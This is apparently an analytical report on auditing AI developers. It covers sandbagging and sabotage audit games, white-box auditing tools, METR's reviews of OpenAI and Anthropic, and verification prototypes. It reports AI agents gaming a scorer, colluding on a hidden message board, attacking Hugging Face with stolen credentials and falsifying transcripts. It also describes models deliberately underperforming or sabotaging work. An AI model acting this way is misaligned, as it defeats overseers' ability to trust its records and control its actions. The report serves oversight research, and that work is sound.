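The auditors correctly suspected Oak in the first phase, but became less suspicious after training it on the wrong tests. They hadn't had time to set up training on the cybersecurity challenges, so they trained Oak on other tests and checked whether its cybersecurity score rose too. That method had worked for Cedar, whose cybersecurity score rose by 17 points after training on one science question. Oak's score didn't rise, because Oak hid only one ability, and the auditors lowered their suspicion to 49%. An auditor worried about one dangerous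 ability therefore needs to train the model on that ability.

Jordan and Joseph explain in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the game was meant to test detection rather than mitigation. Its most useful result, however, is about mitigation. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers remove any possible sandbagging by training the model on the test itself. Detection still matters to anyone who has to decide whether to trust the model or its developer afterwards. Eliciting the model's abilities through training could also fail if the model learned to perform well during training and underperform elsewhere.

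### The planting team also chose the tests

The planting team picked tests that would make the auditors' work difficult. It included hard questions because mistakes on them look natural. It also included tasks that a model can fail without saying anything false, because it expected these to weaken the probes. It chose tic-tac-toe because the small trusted model happened to win or draw 97% of its games, so a larger honest model that played worse would look like it was sandbagging.

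A developer who selects the benchmarks for its own audit has the same opportunity. The game can't show how much of the auditors' failure was due to the tests, because it had no comparison in which the auditors chose them. The planting team also left out four combinations of model and test, because training had damaged an honest model's performance or the test kept timing out. These decisions were reasonable, and the auditors could still run the missing tests themselves, but a real developer could give the same reasons for leaving out a test it expected to fail.

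In other respects the rules favoured the auditors. The planting team had to hand over the weights and every prompt, and it could not train its models to defeat white-box tools.

### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

Auditors did much better in a game that Anthropic ran in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to avoid detection. Two other versions were honest. A person working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do this about 3% of the time.

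The automated auditor used about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its overall summary and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained plain evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, and the summaries of those individual transcripts almost always mentioned it. But this evidence was lost when the auditor combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other, more erratic bad behaviour. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

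So an outside auditor who received only the final summary would have missed two saboteurs, even if everyone who worked on it was honest. Access to the raw transcripts mattered, as did the freedom to choose which ones to read.

The honest models in this game behaved worse than Anthropic's public ones, and Treutlein and colleagues think that the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the honest models had behaved as well. But the game was easy in other ways. All three saboteurs sometimes did things that were clearly deliberate, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. A model that only worked slightly below its ability, or that behaved well whenever it recognised an audit, would be much harder to catch.

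### Whether better tools raised the success rate

These games involved too few models to compare tools reliably. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger set of 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and was further trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was correct.

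| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, the automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

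The three best tools are black-box methods, but they need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives. Without the helper model, which wrote and ran many varied prompts, the same three methods succeeded 34.5–35.0% of the time, slightly less than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs in which the agent could ask the model to continue raw text, it never did.

White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in some models by training them on documents describing those behaviours. When these models had only the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for these models and by 3.8 points for models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

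One reason is that a tool can produce false leads. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. In other cases the agent had the right clue but didn't understand it. With a model that cheated on coding tests, for example, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools.

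White-box tools should matter most when a model doesn't give a truthful explanation of its decisions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models that used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some models gave a true explanation of their rule, some gave a false one and some gave none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

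When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, the best tools, which measured how strongly each part of the input affected the decision, improved the auditor's predictions by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods did not reliably help, apparently because they mostly showed what the model was reading rather than what it based its decision on.

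Zhong and colleagues also proved that a white-box tool can improve the accuracy of the best possible prediction of the model's decision by at most √(*I*/2). Here *I* is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool's output gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples and the model's explanation. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, *I* is zero and no tool can help. Researchers who test a tool on such a model may therefore wrongly conclude that the tool is useless. They may also credit a tool with a discovery that the auditor could have made by asking the model.

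Access to training data has helped more consistently. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that black-box methods failed to expose models secretly loyal to a politician until the auditor knew which politician. But a monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples, though less precisely when they were rare.

Newer white-box tools may do better than the ones in these comparisons. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) modified a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Their changes reduced its false claims and improved its results on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a model had silently made something up. However, training the tool for longer made it worse at some of these tasks.

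### How closely a planted fault resembles a real one

An audit game is a good guide to real audits only if planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven different methods. They matched the models so that each quirk showed up about equally often in behaviour, but white-box tools still found it far more easily in some models than in others.

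Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model a short round of specialised training. Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the fault into one of the model's normal training stages, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. This often made it harder to find. Faults that a model had learned from another model's answers were usually much harder still. White-box tools may therefore look better in audit games than they would in real audits.

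Planting can also bias the results in the other direction, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that they had become worse at ordinary conversation. After the researchers replanted the same rules by a gentler method, one white-box tool tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some tools that did badly in *Pando* might therefore do better on undamaged models, although the evidence is only correlational.

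Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools they tried helped to find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find. Auditors without white-box tools did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. The agent began every audit with ten of the model's answers to questions about the kind of patient concerned. A developer who chose those ten answers could have left out any whose reasoning mentioned the bias.

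The sandbagging game had one team of auditors and two sandbagging models made from the same original model, so we can't estimate a reliable detection rate from its results. The human games also measure only how well auditors find faults that somebody has already thought of, because the planting team knows what it planted.

The auditors in these games received the real model. If the planting team had secretly given them an honest model instead of Cedar, training that model on correct answers would have revealed nothing about Cedar. None of these games tested whether the auditors would have noticed the swap.

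## Case reports from auditors admitted to AI companies

Auditors who enter a real AI company never find out what they missed, whereas the organisers of an audit game can tell them afterwards. The best evidence about auditors' work at real companies is therefore their own account of what they asked for, what they received and what they took on trust. The most detailed accounts come from METR, a nonprofit, and one concerns an incident in which both the developer and its agents influenced the evidence.

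### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Some tasks were impossible, and agents looking for ways to cheat on them found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers seem to have been looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked.

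Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI controlled most of the conditions:

- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards from May and that they compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.
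- The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. None of them asked whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.
- The plan allowed two days on site.
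- The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems. They could only ask for data, which OpenAI then put together.
- They could not run the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that it had locked the research model away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI could redact anything non-public apart from the general scope and terms of the work.

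Without access to the main model, the investigators could describe what the agents did but couldn't run experiments, such as giving the model the same task without the message board to see whether it would still attack anyone.

The redactions seem to have done less damage. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the published text marks a removal.

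### Most of the attack was missing from the first transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how OpenAI had built the datasets or what was missing from them.

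OpenAI invited the investigators back to clear this up. Before the second visit, they described a broader set of data that would settle the matter, but offered to go ahead without it if they could say in their report what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the data because collecting it would have taken much longer.

During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators then measured how much this search had missed. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found only three of the 15. A sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even at 48%, most of the attack would be missing from the transcripts. OpenAI searched more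 thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

An auditor could make this kind of check with computing bills, as in the earlier example of a list with missing runs. The message board was a second record of the same events, and OpenAI had not filtered it for signs of intrusion.

OpenAI then invited the investigators a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. The set contained the two models' ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July whose transcripts mentioned the board. Some were already in the first set, and the two sets together held about 1,300. The investigators traced another 100 random messages and found the likely author of 99. If those matches are right, agents outside the set are unlikely to have written more than about 5% of the messages. The transcripts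 had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments had sometimes been reset, so METR estimated that the data covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

With the larger set, the investigators could see who had written and read each message, and they worked out that the attack had grown out of large joint projects to fool the scorer. Searching for signs of intrusion is a poor way to discover this, because it mostly turns up transcripts in which agents were already breaking into something. All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from the last two of the six days on site.

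If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, the investigators would have lacked most of the relevant transcripts, even though OpenAI had altered nothing. There is no sign that OpenAI was hiding them. Its own investigation was still under way, and it confirmed the gap with a larger sample than the investigators had used, then supplied the missing transcripts. But the investigators discovered the size of the gap only because they could compare the transcripts with the message board. OpenAI had also agreed at the outset that they could publish the general scope and terms of their work, which may have given it a reason to fix the problem before readers heard about it.

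### Records that the agents had falsified

The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the permitted way. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the belief led many agents to look for ways to make their transcripts misrepresent what they had done. At least a fifth of them expressed a clear interest in doing this.

The investigators found clear evidence of falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the recorded output was an obvious dummy word instead of the result the command should have produced. All the cases they found were small tests like this, and easy to recognise once somebody looked. The falsified actions seem to have been aimed at deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people.

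An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification completely. The investigators found examples only on the third visit, while following up that search, and then checked every transcript for tampering. Having the agents' raw reasoning helped. The agents showed little interest in disguising it, and in the cases that METR quotes, they remarked with some excitement that a trick had worked. An auditor who received only the actions and outputs would have had much less evidence.

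Successful tampering is by nature hard to see, so the cases that came to light may be the clumsy ones. METR argues that there is a wide gap between these small tests and tampering good enough to erase all trace of itself, and that investigators would expect to find some cases in between if agents had got that far. This is a reasonable argument for the period up to 13 July. After that date, however, agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems, which might have let them change finished transcripts or delete messages. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board, but they had no transcripts from the later days and couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's choice of dates therefore made the agents' tampering harder to check. (Logs that reveal later changes would help with the tampering, but not with the dates.)

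As far as anyone can tell, the developer's selection distorted the evidence much more than the agents' tampering did. OpenAI's first set of transcripts left out around 70% of the attack, whereas the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

### AI readers that described the conduct too kindly

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is often a word or part of one). Three people could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use.

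The AI readers made ordinary mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to look again, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

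The investigators did not catch either reader in an outright lie, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. They warned that the summaries might overstate how honest the agents were and how well they worked together.

A bias like this would hardly affect the count of messages on the board, which depends little on a reader's judgment. It matters more for METR's finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people, because that finding rests largely on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the reader excuses deception, its searches will miss some of it. The investigators checked extracts by hand where they could, but these were hard to understand without a lot of context. Giving the readers better instructions helped somewhat.

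An auditor could measure the AI reader's bias by slipping in transcripts that people had already judged and counting how often the reader described them accurately. A second AI reader from another developer would also help, since it would be less likely to make the same errors.

### Four companies and a silent way out

METR had worked under different terms on an earlier project, the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

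METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. No company could veto the public text, although each saw a draft a week before publication and could suggest corrections. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some of its evaluation reports for approval. The assessment also covered a fixed month instead of a particular model's release, which gave the companies less opportunity to choose a flattering moment.

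However, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without anyone outside knowing, even after reading METR's private report about it.

Suppose ten companies join an assessment like this one, five with sound safeguards and five with weak ones. After reading the private findings, three of the weak ones leave. The published report covers seven companies, five of which (71%) have sound safeguards, although only half of those that joined did. If readers knew all ten names, they could be suspicious of the three that disappeared. But if companies leave silently, readers can't distinguish them from companies that never joined. If there are ten of those, half with weak safeguards, then 13 companies are absent from the report, and eight of them have weak safeguards rather than just the three that left. Developers in Dye's model can stay silent about bad results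 for the same reason, since they might never have tested their products.

Readers of the *Frontier Risk Report* don't know whether a fifth company joined and left. The option to leave gives no reason to doubt METR's conclusion that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, because the four companies let that conclusion stand even though they could have left. METR also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment very hard to shut down. Readers should be slower to apply this more reassuring finding to the rest of the industry, because a company with weaker security might have chosen to leave.

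A company's option to withdraw can also affect a report when no company uses it, because it gives the auditor a reason to avoid annoying the company. METR acknowledged that its wish to keep good relations with the companies had influenced the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to dispute. It mentioned redactions in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

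METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Leaving out weak claims is normal editing if the same standard applies to flattering ones. But the only omissions METR mentions are of unflattering claims, and if it was stricter with those, the report makes the companies look a little better than the evidence does, even though every sentence is true.

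The argument for letting companies withdraw secretly is that they might otherwise have refused to take part. Di Tillio and colleagues showed in theory that an evaluator can do better by tolerating some selection than by insisting on seeing everything and being refused. But METR could have announced the participants at the start and still let them withdraw, as a medical register lists trials before anyone knows the results. Some companies might then have declined to join, but readers would have known which participants finished.

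### The assurance checklist

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports about the risks from its own models. METR's *Updates* list five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. In such a review, the company argues in writing that its models are safe enough, and the auditor examines the argument and whatever evidence the company supplies.

The first case report is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 sabotaging its work in a way that would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review, and samples of data from Anthropic's own tests.

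The reviewers knew that their judgment depended on facts they could not observe, so they sent Anthropic an assurance checklist. This was a list of ten assumptions, each of which Anthropic had to confirm or decline to confirm, with a short explanation. Among them were:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly hide a dangerous ability.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
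- Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought, which could teach it to hide them.
- METR's access was good enough to get about the same performance from the model as Anthropic's own staff could.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities might be.

The last of these is close to Milgrom's statement "I have reported everything I know." A checklist, like a signed list of runs, turns an omission into a false statement. This helps only if the auditor can check at least some of the answers.

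METR tried to check Anthropic's answers in two ways. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew one was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to see whether their accounts agreed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had managed to interview one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist. One interview could expose a false answer if employees widely knew it was false, but probably not if only a few did.

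Follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, but it mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning. The reviewers thought the model might have learned to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning without planning to, though they considered this unlikely.

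The auditors could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model than into earlier ones, and took them on trust. These estimates were relevant to how much more capable the new model could be. The auditors also relied on Anthropic's statement that no employee had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage.

METR was able to publish the questions but not the answers. Its earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was even less open. METR's Lucas Sato explained in an online comment that it also had to remove some of the checklist's wording for that evaluation.

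### Checking what the company blacked out

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. The reviewers compared the full report with the public one to see how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were true, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of their disagreements with the report. In 2025 they found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. The only removed material that mattered to their assessment was about the increase in computing power and the differences between the two models.

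METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, applied the same test to the report on Claude Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had removed five passages. The reviewers accepted all five removals, but thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside, and that "public safety" was an incomplete description of the reason for removing another.

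A redaction review helps protect readers from a company that hides bad news by calling it a trade secret, but it covers only what the company wrote down and then removed. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from the reviewers, and much of that information was never in the report. METR states that it did not review whether leaving out each piece was appropriate.

Some of this private information changed the reviewers' minds. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether the tasks in the model's training rewarded it for seeking power, and the reviewers thought the report explained this poorly. After seeing more results, they downgraded the problem from significant to minor. They also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. These tasks could have been unusually bad, but Anthropic had done a basic check by hand and found them no more worrying than the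 rest. Anthropic also told the reviewers that the method used in another test had been faulty, and that the model was probably worse at secret sabotage than the published score suggested. This reassured them slightly about the model, but made them expect more undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

The most telling discrepancy was in public material. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees surveyed believed that the model, given better tools, could replace a junior researcher within three months. According to its own technical documentation, five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, such as having misunderstood the question, but the reviewers worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Anthropic left the five initial answers out of its summary.

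Anthropic could have vetoed the March review, but it had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was in progress, so readers could have noticed if nothing appeared. That makes a veto much less useful to a company than withdrawing silently. In the end, Anthropic had METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about how the new model differed from the last one.

### Whether later reviews verified more

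| Review | Subject | What METR had besides Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Checklist answers, internal documents, one structured interview |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | A draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | AI that automates research | Further non-public material |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Nothing |
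| November 2026 | AI that automates research | Extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews |

In its May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and it considered the survey too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field since its release. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR repeated in an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

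The October 2026 review involved the least checking. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers had begun before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators that autumn, and they expected different terms for later work.

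In November, METR published an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

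Readers got much less of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a note at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which is plausible, was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose that the redactions had happened, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

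Readers can still assess part of the argument. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a combined index of test scores since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. But readers can't judge how much the hidden evidence should change the conclusions they draw from these numbers. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

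The deeper access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty and gave readers little sign that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

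The best-informed of these reviews was also the hardest for outsiders to check. In 2025, readers could see most of Anthropic's argument and METR's objections to it, but METR had verified little. In November 2026, METR had verified far more, and readers had to rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

### The dispute over independence

Critics doubt that an auditor in this position can be independent. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict on Anthropic without the evidence. Raji and colleagues raised the same worry in 2022 about any auditor whom the audited company picks, pays and admits on its own terms.

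Payment is the weakest part of this case against METR. It took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic for these investigations, only free use of their models. METR spent the $400,000 in credits from OpenAI on the investigation itself, and according to its *Updates* it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It doesn't depend on AI companies for its income as the Gujarat auditors depended on factories.

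METR depends on AI companies for access. It wrote that during the OpenAI investigation it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this concern influenced its judgment when it edited the report and negotiated redactions. It still stood by its conclusions. Readers can't check how large the influence was, because they see only the final text.

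In at least four of the five reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Even a strict reviewer would have agreed if the risk really was low, so the agreement is little evidence of whether METR was lenient. METR's criticisms are better evidence, because a reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have had no reason to publish that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate or that Anthropic had miscounted a survey.

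METR defends these arrangements as a large improvement on what came before, and as practice for something stricter. The errors and omissions METR found are the strongest support for this. Without outside reviewers, the public would have had only Anthropic's first answer about pressure on the chain of thought, or no answer, and nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close its private estimate was to two. If the investigators at OpenAI had accepted the first 285 transcripts, they would not have needed a third visit and might never have learned that agents had falsified some of the records.

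In each of these successes, the company answered questions and handed over more data when asked. They are good evidence that outside auditors can correct honest mistakes and incomplete accounts. A company determined to conceal something could falsely confirm every assumption on a checklist, supply a convincing but incomplete set of transcripts, and keep the auditor away from any second record that would reveal what was missing. None of METR's reports describes METR catching such a company, so they can't be used to estimate how often METR would do so.

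## Prototypes that prove which model and which records were examined

METR's auditors had to trust that the models they tested were the ones the companies used, and that the records the companies supplied were complete and unaltered. Even careful reading of transcripts can't settle either point. Researchers have built prototypes that replace some of this trust with statistics, cryptography or special hardware.

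### Detecting a substituted model from outside

Outsiders usually reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns text. The company running it can secretly answer with a different model, most often a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found model substitution and deceptive claims among them.

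*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) detects a changed model by comparing two samples of replies. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the API about ten times each, and does the same with a trusted copy of the model. If replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do, the two models probably differ. With a 5% false alarm rate, the test typically caught 77% of changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test was much weaker when the change in precision was small.

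In summer 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. Chance alone would produce one or two flags. A flag doesn't prove fraud, though, because a mistake in setting up the model can also change its replies.

A dishonest provider can evade this test by cheating only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a quantised model gave 20% of the replies, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it flagged an honest one. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

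*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for partial substitution by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift the scores of the whole batch, so the test first corrects for any shared shift. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The test raises an alarm if that count exceeds a threshold, which is between five and eight out of 200 replies depending on the setting.

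When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the one from 2024, detected no substitutions in the same comparison. But the new test often missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform. It detected this substitute 42% of the time with short replies and almost never with long ones. Even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time with long replies.

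All these methods need a trusted copy of the model, or at least samples from one. An auditor who has the weights and the random numbers the provider used can check a particular reply instead of comparing averages, a distinction that *DiFR* (2025) draws. Auditors rarely have a commercial model's weights, but they could save replies during an audit and later compare them with replies from the public product, since Gao and colleagues' test also works on two samples from the same API at different times. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the product had become less safe.

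Another approach, described in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), requires the developer's help. The auditor prepares a secret list of words for each model and trains an add-on that makes the model use those words more often when it summarises its reasoning. The auditor can later check published summaries for this pattern. This tests only the summary, so a provider could have the right model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

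### Fixing the evidence before the auditor chooses

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix its evidence without revealing it. For the 5,000 transcripts in the office case, it could work like this:

1. The developer adds a secret random number to each transcript and computes a digest of the result. Changing one letter of the transcript would change the digest completely.
2. It combines the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until only one digest, called the root, remains.
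3. It gives the auditor the root and the number of transcripts.
4. The auditor picks transcript numbers at random.
5. The developer hands over those transcripts, each with its random number and the 13 digests needed to recompute the root.

If the developer has altered or swapped a transcript since step 3, the auditor's root won't match.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose the model deletes files in 10% of its runs and the auditor asks for 50 transcripts. If the auditor names the numbers before seeing the root, the developer can put clean transcripts in those 50 places, and every check will succeed. If the root comes first, the chance that all 50 are clean is about 0.5%. (In the sealed audit, the auditor makes the commitment instead, to fix its own selection.)

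The same order protects a test of the weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor reveals the test questions. Otherwise, the developer could train the model on those questions and then commit to the improved version.

Some systems calculate the sample from the commitment, so no auditor has to be present. A developer can then make many slightly different commitments and keep one that produces a convenient sample. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) accounts for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so a developer who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has about a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of passing.

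### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

Records accumulate every day, so a single commitment soon goes out of date. In an append-only log, each new root covers all the entries, old and new. The operator can prove with a few digests that the earlier entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who saved Monday's root can check on Friday that nobody has rewritten Monday's entries.

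The saved roots must be stored where neither the developer's staff nor the model can edit them. If the developer keeps the only copy, an engineer, or an agent with stolen credentials, can rewrite the log and replace the roots to match. Sending each root to several outside organisations prevents this. The organisations can also compare roots to check whether the developer is showing different logs to different people. Sharing the roots doesn't reveal what the log entries contain.

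A log protects an entry only after the company has sent out a root that covers it. If roots go out once a day, someone has up to a day to change the latest entries. The model must also have no access to the system that writes the entries. If an agent falsifies a command's output before it reaches the log, as some in the Hugging Face attack may have done, the log preserves a false entry.

### Audits inside secure hardware

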